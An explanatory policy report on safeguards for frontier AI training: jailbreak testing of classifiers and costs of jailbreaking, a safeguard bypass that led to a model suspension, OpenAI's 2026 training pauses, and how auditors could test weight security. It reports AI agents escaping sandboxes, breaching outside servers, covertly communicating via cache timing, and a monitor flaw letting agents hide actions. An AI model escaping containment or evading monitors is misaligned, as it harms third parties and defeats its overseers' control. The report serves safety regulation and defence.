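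Account-level monitoring is slower and lets the developer look for patterns across many conversations. Nobody is waiting for an answer, so the analysis can be more thorough. In a 2024 plan, Anthropic described using a cheap model to scan conversations and a stronger one to examine anything suspicious. The developer can then ban the user or contact the police.

Vetted access, which OpenAI uses for Astra's most advanced cyber features, reduces the number of people who can misuse a feature. But an attacker might steal a vetted user's login, and many defenders have to wait for access.

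Rapid response deals with jailbreaks that get past the other safeguards. Anthropic planned to retrain its classifiers on each new jailbreak and test the retrained classifiers before deploying them. If that took too long, it would temporarily strengthen the model's instructions. OpenAI has a team available around the clock to investigate new findings about Astra.

Several imperfect layers can work well together if they fail on different requests. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks, and their failures are unrelated, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But if every attack that gets past one layer also gets past the other two, 10% of attacks still succeed. A developer should therefore test the complete system as well as its parts.

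### Anthropic's classifiers

The most detailed public evidence on classifiers comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Anthropic's own researchers. They started with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects in ordinary language. It might permit high-school chemistry and forbid the purification of restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training wrote example requests and answers for these subjects. The researchers then translated and paraphrased the examples, combined them with known jailbreaks, and trained the classifiers on them. To cover a new danger, they can edit the list and repeat the process.

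The researchers invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly all requests in a dangerous field. The participants had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Nobody got more than six answered in detail similar to the unprotected model's.

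This early version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The researchers therefore trained new classifiers for chemical weapons and ran automated tests on them with jailbreaks held out of the training data. The model refused over 95% of the attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more compute.

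These results are for two different systems. The first withstood thousands of hours of human attack but was impractical, and the more practical second system faced only automated tests. A regulator should ask for robustness, wrongful refusals and cost all to be measured on the version that the developer intends to release.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, came closer to this. They found attacks that got past the earlier design and replaced its separate input and output checks with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates each answer together with the request. To save compute, they then had a lightweight classifier screen every conversation and pass about 10% to a better one. Finally, they added linear probes, simple formulas that detect harmful content from the numbers the protected model computes as it writes.

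Red teams attacked each version with eight weapons questions. In the table, an attack is high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Compute use is relative to the earlier design.

| System | Red-teaming | High-risk attacks | Attacks that answered all eight questions | Relative compute cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
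| Earlier input and output classifiers | 695,000 queries | 13 | Four, after 27 hours on average | 1 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 queries | 2 | One, after 100 hours | 1.5 |
| Two-stage classifiers | 569,000 queries | 5 | None in the bounty programme | About 0.3 |
| Two-stage classifiers with probes | Over 1,700 hours | Lowest rate of the four | None | Less than 0.04 |

The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. For a service that handles 10 million exchanges a day, that would be 5,000 flagged exchanges, compared with 38,000 extra refusals at the earlier rate of 0.38%. If the earlier design added about 24% to the cost of running a model, the final one should add around 1%. Cost is therefore no longer a good reason for a developer to leave classifiers out.

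The improvement in robustness is less certain. The red team found two high-risk attacks on the exchange classifier, compared with about four expected at the earlier design's rate. If attacks turn up at random, a design no better than the earlier one would produce a result that low about one time in five. The later systems add to the evidence, but the researchers also changed the questions and the rewards.

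According to a footnote in the same paper, nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but expert testers outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty thus measures what its participants can do, and the most capable attackers may not take part.

Attacks that get past the classifiers can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks of the kind that had defeated the earlier design and measured how well Claude Opus 4 answered difficult science questions under each. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one and to 32.3% under the other. The gap suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

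### How much effort a jailbreak takes

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. According to UKTN (2025), the time the institute needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours. The institute still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

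*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on this work, attributes the improvement to investment in defences such as separate classifiers rather than to the models' greater capability. Protection is also uneven. Testers needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but much less time for other kinds of harm. A regulator therefore can't expect a larger model to be safer just because it is more capable, and should see test results for each kind of harm.

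In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The hours experts spent building such a tool don't slow down an attacker who has a copy. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's red team had got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours.

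In June, Anthropic said that government, private and internal teams, including the UK institute, had tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. This looks much better than the six hours for ChatGPT, but the two results are hard to compare. Getting some hacking tips is easier than defeating the safeguards across a whole field, and a specialist with good tools may get as much done in an hour as a beginner does in many.

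It is more useful to compare models by how much money an attacker would need to jailbreak them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. It jailbroke both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the costs differed more than a hundredfold across the four models, so the weakest must have cost less than about $140 to jailbreak.

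The testers got as far as $14,000, but a jailbreak may cost much more. That $14,000 is slightly more than the $10,000 RAND allows a capable lone hacker, but a criminal group in RAND's classification could spend 70 times the testers' figure. The test therefore gives some assurance about individuals and very little about organised groups.

The large differences also mean that when one model refuses a request, the user can often take it to another, unless the request needs abilities that only the newest model has.

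### What a developer's own test cannot show

OpenAI reported in September that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If the tests were the same for both models, this is a real improvement, with the share of requests not refused falling from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of nearly five. The figure seems to cover only the model's own refusals, so classifiers and monitoring might stop some of the remaining 8.5%.

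However, an attacker can try again after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59% chance that at least one worked. Real attempts are not independent, but attackers can repeat whatever works and share it with others. The average refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of how well a model resists a determined attacker.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of tests or describe the harm that the successful requests could have done. It also doesn't specify whether the tests included jailbreaks that OpenAI had already used to train Astra. If they did, the score would partly measure how well Astra had learned those attacks. A developer can avoid this by keeping some attacks out of training, as Sharma and colleagues did, but its tests still can't include attacks that nobody has thought of yet. This is one reason for outsiders to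 repeat the tests.

Even a test with no successful attacks leaves considerable uncertainty. If testers find nothing in *n* hours, the true rate of discovery could still be as high as about 3/*n* per hour, at 95% confidence. For the 1,700 hours that red teams spent on Anthropic's final classifiers, that means up to one universal jailbreak about every 570 hours. At that rate, 100 people of similar skill who each spent ten hours a week attacking a public service could find almost two a week.

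This makes the speed of the developer's response as important as the test itself. If discoveries come at random at a rate *r*, and each stays open for a time *t*, the share of time with at least one open jailbreak is

1 − e^(−*rt*)

At 1.8 discoveries a week, a developer that takes two days to fix each jailbreak would have an unfixed one about 40% of the time. If each fix takes four hours, this falls to about 4%. These figures are pessimistic because the true discovery rate may be far lower. But they also assume that the developer learns of every jailbreak, and a careful attacker would keep one secret. A regulator should therefore set a pass mark for detection and repair too, and test it by using a new jailbreak without warning the developer.

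Sharma and colleagues also found a fault that testing the classifiers alone would have missed. An error in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens after a classifier had flagged an answer, which made it seem that one participant had found a universal jailbreak.

### Why Fable 5 was suspended

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 was suspended in June 2026 over its safeguards. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June alongside Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small number of trusted partners. The US government then learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

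On 12 June, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic argued that the bypass was not dangerous. It reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code. In its view, the researchers had reached only the safety margin. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

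Most of these details come from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that its model was safe. But even if its account is right, the company and the government had not agreed on what would count as a failure. Anthropic believes it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If that is true and a single bypass counts as a failure, no developer could release a model.

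After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Assessors score how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a working attack, and how easy it is to discover. They may raise the resulting level but not lower it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools stays at CJS-0, whatever its other scores.

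A regulator could use such a scale to forbid release while any jailbreak at CJS-3 or above remains unfixed. But because the scale compares a jailbreak with existing tools, the same jailbreak would get a lower score once competitors had released similar models with weak safeguards, and the scale could work like a marginal-risk clause. To prevent this, the regulator could compare the new model with the tools available when it approved the training run.

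### Should training wait for these safeguards?

One argument for making training wait is that people use and test a model long before its release. OpenAI's production safeguards were off as part of its testing procedure during the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. OpenAI says its later tests suggest that those safeguards would have prevented the break-in. If so, the company had suitable protection but was not using it. Testers have to switch off refusals to find out what a model can do, and they then depend on containment. But only certain tests require this, and the safeguards could be on the rest of the time.

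OpenAI has partly accepted this argument. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described an urgent need to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training.

The other main argument is that the financial pressure to call the safeguards ready is greatest when training ends, just when the developer has to judge them. By then the developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars. Delaying the release doesn't lose any of that money, but managers may feel that it does, and each month of waiting does lose revenue while competitors catch up.

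In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the model's cyber safeguards by moving staff from other teams, which suggests that much of the work remained to be done late in development. The biology safeguards were still unfinished at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company released the model with almost all biology queries blocked because refining the classifier first would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

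The case against waiting for misuse safeguards before training is that a developer can withhold the trained model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. OpenAI wrote in November that it was holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A developer can still let defenders use a withheld model to repair their systems. But thieves may still try to steal it, so withholding is a good solution only if the weights are secure.

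Safeguards are also hard to fit to a model that doesn't exist yet. For example, the Anthropic classifiers that use the least compute depend on numbers that the protected model computes. A developer can't know exactly which requests to block until it knows what the new model does better than existing ones. After launching Fable 5, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the biology rules, consulting experts and retraining the classifier. The new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model, but it still blocked professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

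But Fable 5's biology classifier also weakens this objection. Much of the later tuning made the model more useful to honest users. Before training starts, a developer could prepare a crude classifier that blocks a whole field, then make it more precise once it has the model. It would still have to test whether the classifier withstands attacks on the new model, which it can't do in advance.

How much a regulator should require before training depends largely on whether it could refuse to let a developer release a finished model. If it could, making training wait for every release safeguard would achieve little and delay useful research. If it would probably give in to a company that had already paid for training, it should require more before training starts, when a refusal costs the company less.

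A reasonable compromise would be to require, before training, only the safeguards that can exist by then. The developer would show that its current safeguards meet the pass marks on its best existing model. The regulator would fix the list of routes and the pass marks for the new model before the run begins, so nobody could relax them later to protect an expensive investment.

OpenAI lists filtering the training data among the possible safeguards against misuse, and a developer has to do most of it before training. If the developer removes specific dangerous knowledge from the data, the model may never learn it, and a jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model doesn't have. Filtering would also offer some protection after a theft, since a thief would have to find the missing material and train the model on it. But vetted scientists would be using a model that lacks this knowledge too. A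 regulator should decide what to filter when it approves the run, because afterwards the developer could only try to remove the knowledge from the trained model.

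## The training runs OpenAI held back in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it strengthened its protections. This is the closest anyone has come to having to meet security and misuse conditions before using more training compute. No regulator took part, so OpenAI itself set the conditions, judged whether it had met them and decided when to resume.

### Two reasons to slow down

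In July, OpenAI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype broke out of a test of their hacking skills and into servers at Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, reports that OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week later. OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had never meant to release the prototype and had since deactivated it, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access.

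Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. Such a stop affects much more than training, because AI agents now do a large part of the company's research. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Fortune (2026).

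The second reason was Astra, a model that had played no part in the break-in. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in the model. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

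On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. That pause seems to have ended by then, but the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused any of its development over safety concerns. The company restarted the large run on 28 August and formally placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September. It continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

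Reinforcement learning needs particular care because the model acts on real computers while it trains, whereas in pretraining it only learns to predict text. During reinforcement learning, a model may write code, run it and use a browser to complete a task. If the quickest way to earn a reward involves accessing someone else's server, training can reinforce that behavior.

### What had to be in place

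OpenAI does not seem to have published a checklist for restarting the run. Its posts from August and September describe these requirements:

- Workloads that run code written by a model need stronger sandboxes. So does any software that a model's output could compromise.
- Several network controls separate the riskier work from the internet, so that an attacker who compromises one program should not be able to get out.
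- Security testing has to be continuous. OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced permanent access rights, and invested in using its own models to keep attacking the boundaries.
- Monitoring must cover all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Previously it had concentrated on the work OpenAI considered most dangerous.
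- Researchers need more evidence that the model behaves as intended throughout training. OpenAI ran smaller training runs first to study the models' behaviour and test the safeguards.

OpenAI started with smaller runs and used their results to help decide whether to proceed to a larger one, which resembles a compute gate. But it has not published which results would have kept the large run on hold.

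The monitoring requirement is the most specific. Simple classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning, tool use and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A regulator should copy this last rule because it means staff pause a run when they are uncertain.

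On that timetable, an agent might have about an hour between detection and the pause. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July through its new system, which raised an alert around 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, so a pause an hour after the alert would have come before the breach. The replay is weaker evidence than a test on an unfamiliar attack, because the engineers knew about the incident when they built the system.

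To gather evidence of aligned behaviour, OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the July evaluation and placed tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but a training run can include millions of attempts at tasks. If a model misbehaved in one attempt out of 100,000, a few hundred tests would almost certainly miss it, but the model would misbehave about 100 times in ten million attempts.

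The larger runs OpenAI held back were also for future versions of Astra. The tests therefore measured the predecessor of the model OpenAI was about to train, so even excellent results should not replace containment.

### What the delay cost

OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the monitored inference, the process of running models to produce outputs. The percentage increase in the company's total compute should be smaller. For instance, if monitored inference took up 40% of a developer's compute, monitoring would add about 8% to the total. OpenAI warned that the increase varies substantially between workloads.

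OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Forlini reports that a spokesperson told reporters Astra's release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks", partly because of the pause and partly because OpenAI took extra time over safety.

OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the more secure environments first. This partly answers the objection that a pause also stops the research needed to continue safely. A regulator could allow the same sequence, provided the safety research itself meets the new requirements.

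### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI was stricter than this in one respect, because it began pausing work on 7 August, when it only suspected that Astra was Critical. It had already restarted the large run by the time it made the formal designation, so a rule that waited for the designation would not have delayed anything in August.

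In another respect, OpenAI did less than a plain reading of the rule requires. It paused only the Astra development activities that failed its new requirements. That is defensible if the requirements were adequate, since the rule allows development once adequate standards exist, but outsiders could not judge whether they were.

OpenAI publicly described the new requirements on 18 August, ten days before it restarted the large run. It presented them as examples of standards that it had "defined and started implementing", and gave few measurable pass marks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported the same day that the company was still rewriting the framework. So OpenAI published an outline before the restart, but apparently no complete standard. It may have had a complete standard internally, which would satisfy the rule, because the rule requires OpenAI to specify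 a standard but does not require it to publish one.

A committee of OpenAI's board oversees the decisions executives make on the Safety Advisory Group's advice. The closest thing to an outside check was a three-week exercise by one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) examined how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored and whether agents could disable the monitors. They finished on 11 August, 17 days before the restart, but assessed the system as it existed on and before 21 July, not the changes OpenAI was making in response to the incident.

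The exercise gave good reason to check those changes, because the two researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI also promised on 7 August to test Astra's capabilities with government agencies and safety organisations. Such tests can show that a model needs strong containment, but not that the containment works. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have confirmed that the new requirements were operating before the large run resumed.

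Outsiders also depended on OpenAI to tell them what had gone wrong. In early September, evidence emerged that another group of its agents had taken over a German wiki page, an incident that Fortune reports OpenAI had failed to disclose. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, following a review it began after the July break-in. A regulator relying on OpenAI's public statements in August would have known about only some of the incidents.

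### The escape of 20 September

On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, a research model in training got limited internet access. It exploited a misconfiguration in the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into network addresses, and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI does not seem to have said publicly which run this was, so it may or may not have been the one it restarted in August.

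The monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use 11 days later, on 1 October (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

OpenAI used the second pause to have teams of agents, running on its best cyber models, attack its own research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and escaped from virtual machines, which are simulated computers meant to isolate a program from the real one. They also found a way to communicate between tasks that were meant to be isolated, by altering data in a processor's cache, its small fast memory, and timing how long the data took to load.

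OpenAI had left a few connections open for purposes such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services". A regulator should therefore ask for a list of every remaining connection, even those with harmless purposes.

One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, but no new version had come out because nobody then knew the fault was a security problem. A developer could therefore have installed every official update and remained vulnerable. Checking that software is up to date is useful, but it would not have detected this flaw, which the attacking agents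 found.

OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions before it resumed. Its agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This doesn't rule out routes that are difficult to use or that the monitors would detect, but the limited wording is probably honest, since no test can exclude every route.

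On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company now trains frontier models without live internet access. The models practise in an "offline world" of stored web pages, where they can browse and use applications without accessing real sites. The approach has practical drawbacks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that an OpenAI security engineer had explained in September that thousands of researchers build and change the training environments, which need many different tools and resources.

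Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued that separating AI data centres from the internet would effectively require moving research teams into them. He doubted that the added security would justify this burden for a company acting alone. The offline world reduces the burden because models can still learn to use the web. Anthropic had also begun restricting its newest models' access to the open internet two weeks before the announcement, so OpenAI was not acting entirely alone.

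OpenAI intends to keep its models offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not describe what those improvements would be. A regulator should define them while the restriction is in force.

The September escape also shows that a regulator can't treat approval as final. OpenAI had designed layers of network protection in August, but a configuration error still let a model out within weeks. A serious containment failure should automatically suspend approval to train until the developer has explained the cause and someone has tested the repair.

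### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument about risk with evidence for each claim, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI as in those industries would be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

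The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several measures that an inspector could check. Developers would keep tamper-proof records of the agents' activity, use checkpoints from the current run to attack the sandboxes, and have serious alerts pause the run automatically. They would also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and block the run if this reaches a set level. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

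Another guideline is to hide the model's written reasoning from the automated graders that decide its rewards. If training punished a model for writing that it planned to cheat, the model might learn to cheat without writing down the plan, and monitors would then lose one of their best sources of evidence.

OpenAI seems to have adopted the idea quickly. By 23 October, the safety cases it uses to decide whether frontier training can proceed included attacks by its own agents, according to a statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). By 18 November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from internal use to release. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that it had also built a "Control Room" that can stop research workloads from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. This shortens the last step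 of a response, but people may take much longer to decide to give the order.

The September proposal has two gaps as a condition for moving to more training compute. First, it applies only to reinforcement learning, so a developer could finish pretraining a much larger model before it had to write a case. Second, OpenAI reviews its own cases, and nobody outside the company has to approve a run.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to exceed a set level of capability, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December. They argue that shared standards would spare careful companies a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI says it had to decide on its own pause without knowing whether other developers applied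 comparable standards. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other tests. Perplexity usually improves fairly smoothly with training compute, so before a run a developer could forecast perplexity more accurately than dangerous abilities. But chief scientist Jakub Pachocki concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous with little change in its perplexity during reinforcement learning, the stage that OpenAI paused in August.

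The criteria for the first limit would focus on whether people can monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as capabilities grow. If that continues, a system that detects an escape in 15 minutes today may miss an escape by a later model, so the developer would have to retest its monitors at every compute step.

### Protecting outsiders and protecting the weights

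OpenAI's pauses were mostly about containment rather than weight security. Some controls serve both purposes, but others do almost nothing for one of them.

| Control | Against a model that tries to get out | Against a thief who wants the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes and virtual machines | Restrict what the model can reach | Help mainly if the thief starts inside one |
| Cutting training off from the internet | Blocks the most direct way out | Blocks remote theft, but not theft by someone on site |
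| Monitoring the model's reasoning and actions | Can reveal an escape while it happens | Does not notice a person copying a file |
| Limits on outgoing data | Slow any transfer, but small harmful messages still get through | Can make copying the weights take months |
| Encrypting stored weights and requiring two people to approve access | Do not restrain a running model | Protect stored copies from intruders and lone insiders |

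On 7 August, OpenAI listed "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" among its steps but gave no details. The security requirements it described on 18 August concern sandboxes, networks and testing. The restart is therefore some evidence that OpenAI had improved its containment, but very little about whether a foreign intelligence service could steal Astra.

Both problems arise if a model tries to copy its own weights to an outside computer. At 10 gigabits per second, copying a terabyte of weights would take about 13 minutes. The September alert came within 15 minutes, and OpenAI's August procedure allows staff another half hour to investigate, so monitoring alone could be too slow. A strict limit might allow only 1 megabit per second, and the same copy would then take about three months. A regulator should require such a limit to contain models as well as to prevent theft.

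Containment also has to extend to contractors. Anthropic and Meta reported incidents similar to OpenAI's, which SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* links to testing by the security firm Irregular. If an outside tester runs a powerful model in a less secure environment, the developer's sandboxes don't contain it. OpenAI promised in August to recommend security controls to its testing partners, and a regulator could make those controls compulsory.

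Someone who stole a model's weights could run it outside the developer's containment, but a model can also escape its sandbox and attack a website while its weights stay on the developer's servers. A developer therefore needs to pass separate tests of containment and weight security. In the containment test, the attacker should start inside the sandbox with the model's tools. In the weight security test, the attacker should start outside the company, or with an ordinary employee's login, and try to reach the weights.

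## Auditing the protections

A regulator deciding on a training run shouldn't rely on the developer's own account of its protections. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors with secure access to non-public information verify developers' claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. Such audits could cover misuse safeguards, containment and weight security. Weight security is the hardest of these to check from outside, because few people can lawfully try to steal a model's weights, whereas anyone can try to jailbreak a public model.

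Auditors do not yet have an agreed method. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked protocols for auditing AI companies seventh on a list of the most important unfinished work, and specifications for top-tier red-teaming second on a separate list of the most cost-effective projects. For now, an auditor would have to adapt ordinary security practice.

### How an audit would proceed

The auditor first needs a claim that could turn out to be false. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends this approach for testing whether models secretly work against their developers, and it suits security equally well. A testable claim would be that a criminal group with ten professionals, $1 million and several months could not copy any checkpoint of the next model from any place where the developer or its suppliers keep one. This specifies the attacker class (OC3) and what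 the developer must protect, whereas "Our weights are secure" is too vague to test.

The audit should cover the whole company. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor who assesses one system correctly can still misjudge the company's overall risk. For example, the company may protect its best-known model well but keep a research version on a less secure cluster, or it may have sent custom weights to a customer's data centre. To find models missing from the company's list of models, the auditor can compare the list with the company's records of chip use. If the listed models account for only 80% of the chip-hours, the company should have to explain the other 20%.

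The auditor then studies the designs and records, including network plans, past incidents and the list of people who can reach the weights. In 2024, Anthropic planned to give employees only temporary access to weights, and only after they used a hardware key, wrote a justification and got a colleague's approval. Under such a system, every grant of access leaves a record that an auditor can check. If 5% of the grants lacked proper approval, a random sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The auditor should draw the sample from the complete log, because a developer choosing the records could leave out the bad ones.

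Records can show that a control exists, but the auditor also has to find out whether it works. For example, a rule may require two people to approve any copying of the weights. A written policy shows that managers want the rule, the software settings show that engineers have installed it, and the logs show that employees use it. To find out whether it would stop a thief, a tester could ask to export a harmless file and give an absurd reason. If the second person approves the request without reading it, the control doesn't work.

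Limits on outgoing data are easier to test. If a developer claims a limit of 1 megabit per second, the auditor can try to send out a 10-gigabyte file of random numbers, which should take about 22 hours. If it arrives in 13 minutes, the real limit is about 100 megabits per second. Alarms need testing too. Anthropic's 2024 plan included planting fake model weights to catch intruders. An auditor could have someone open the fake weights without warning the security team, then time the response.

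Next, a red team tries to reach the weights by any route it can find, within agreed legal and safety limits. The testers should use dummy weights of the same size, stored and protected in the same way, so that a successful attack doesn't create another copy of the real model. A few senior people at the developer have to know about the exercise in case something breaks, but the staff who watch for intruders should not be told.

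Interviews can reveal weaknesses that don't appear in any document. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, argues that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. An auditor might ask engineers what they do when the approval system is slow and a deadline is close. If some admit to sharing a login, the red team can try to exploit that. Interviews should therefore start before the red team finishes its attacks, and managers should not attend.

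For each gap, the auditor records which attackers could use it, who will fix it and by when, and whether it is serious enough to block training. The developer should be able to correct factual errors in the draft report but not change its conclusions. After engineers repair a gap, the testers who found it retry the original attack and variations on it, since the repair may block only the exact route described in the report.

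All this takes time. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance:

- Limited assurance takes a few weeks or months and mostly concerns one system.
- Moderate assurance takes at least months, and adds internal documents, staff interviews and some continuous monitoring.
- High assurance requires an engagement of several years, in which the auditor can examine any area of concern.
- Very high, or "treaty-grade", assurance requires continuous verification designed to detect active deception.

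"Frontier AI Auditing", a paper from January 2026, defines four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. It describes the first level as already achievable, the second as likely to become achievable by the middle of the year, and the two highest as not yet feasible. Auditors at the lower levels can find honest mistakes but are less likely to detect fraud. This is a serious limitation when an audit helps decide whether a developer may move to more training compute, because the developer gains a great deal by hiding a fault. A regulator can partly compensate with unannounced tests, private interviews and heavy penalties for false records.

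### How much failed attacks prove

If a red team makes 20 independent attempts to steal the weights and all of them fail, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that each attempt's chance of success is below about 14%. At a 14% chance, all 20 attempts would still fail about 5% of the time, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05.

In general, if *n* independent attacks all fail, the upper bound at 95% confidence is

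1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. The bound is about 10% after 29 failures, 5% after 59, and 1% after 300. Even a 1% success rate would give real attackers about an 18% chance of at least one theft in 20 independent attempts.

The auditor should set the number of attacks in advance and count them all. If one of the 20 succeeds, the bound rises to about 22%. The developer will repair the fault and may ask the auditor to leave that attack out. The repair improves security, but the successful attack suggests there may be other faults of the same kind. After an important repair, it would be fairer to run a new series of attacks.

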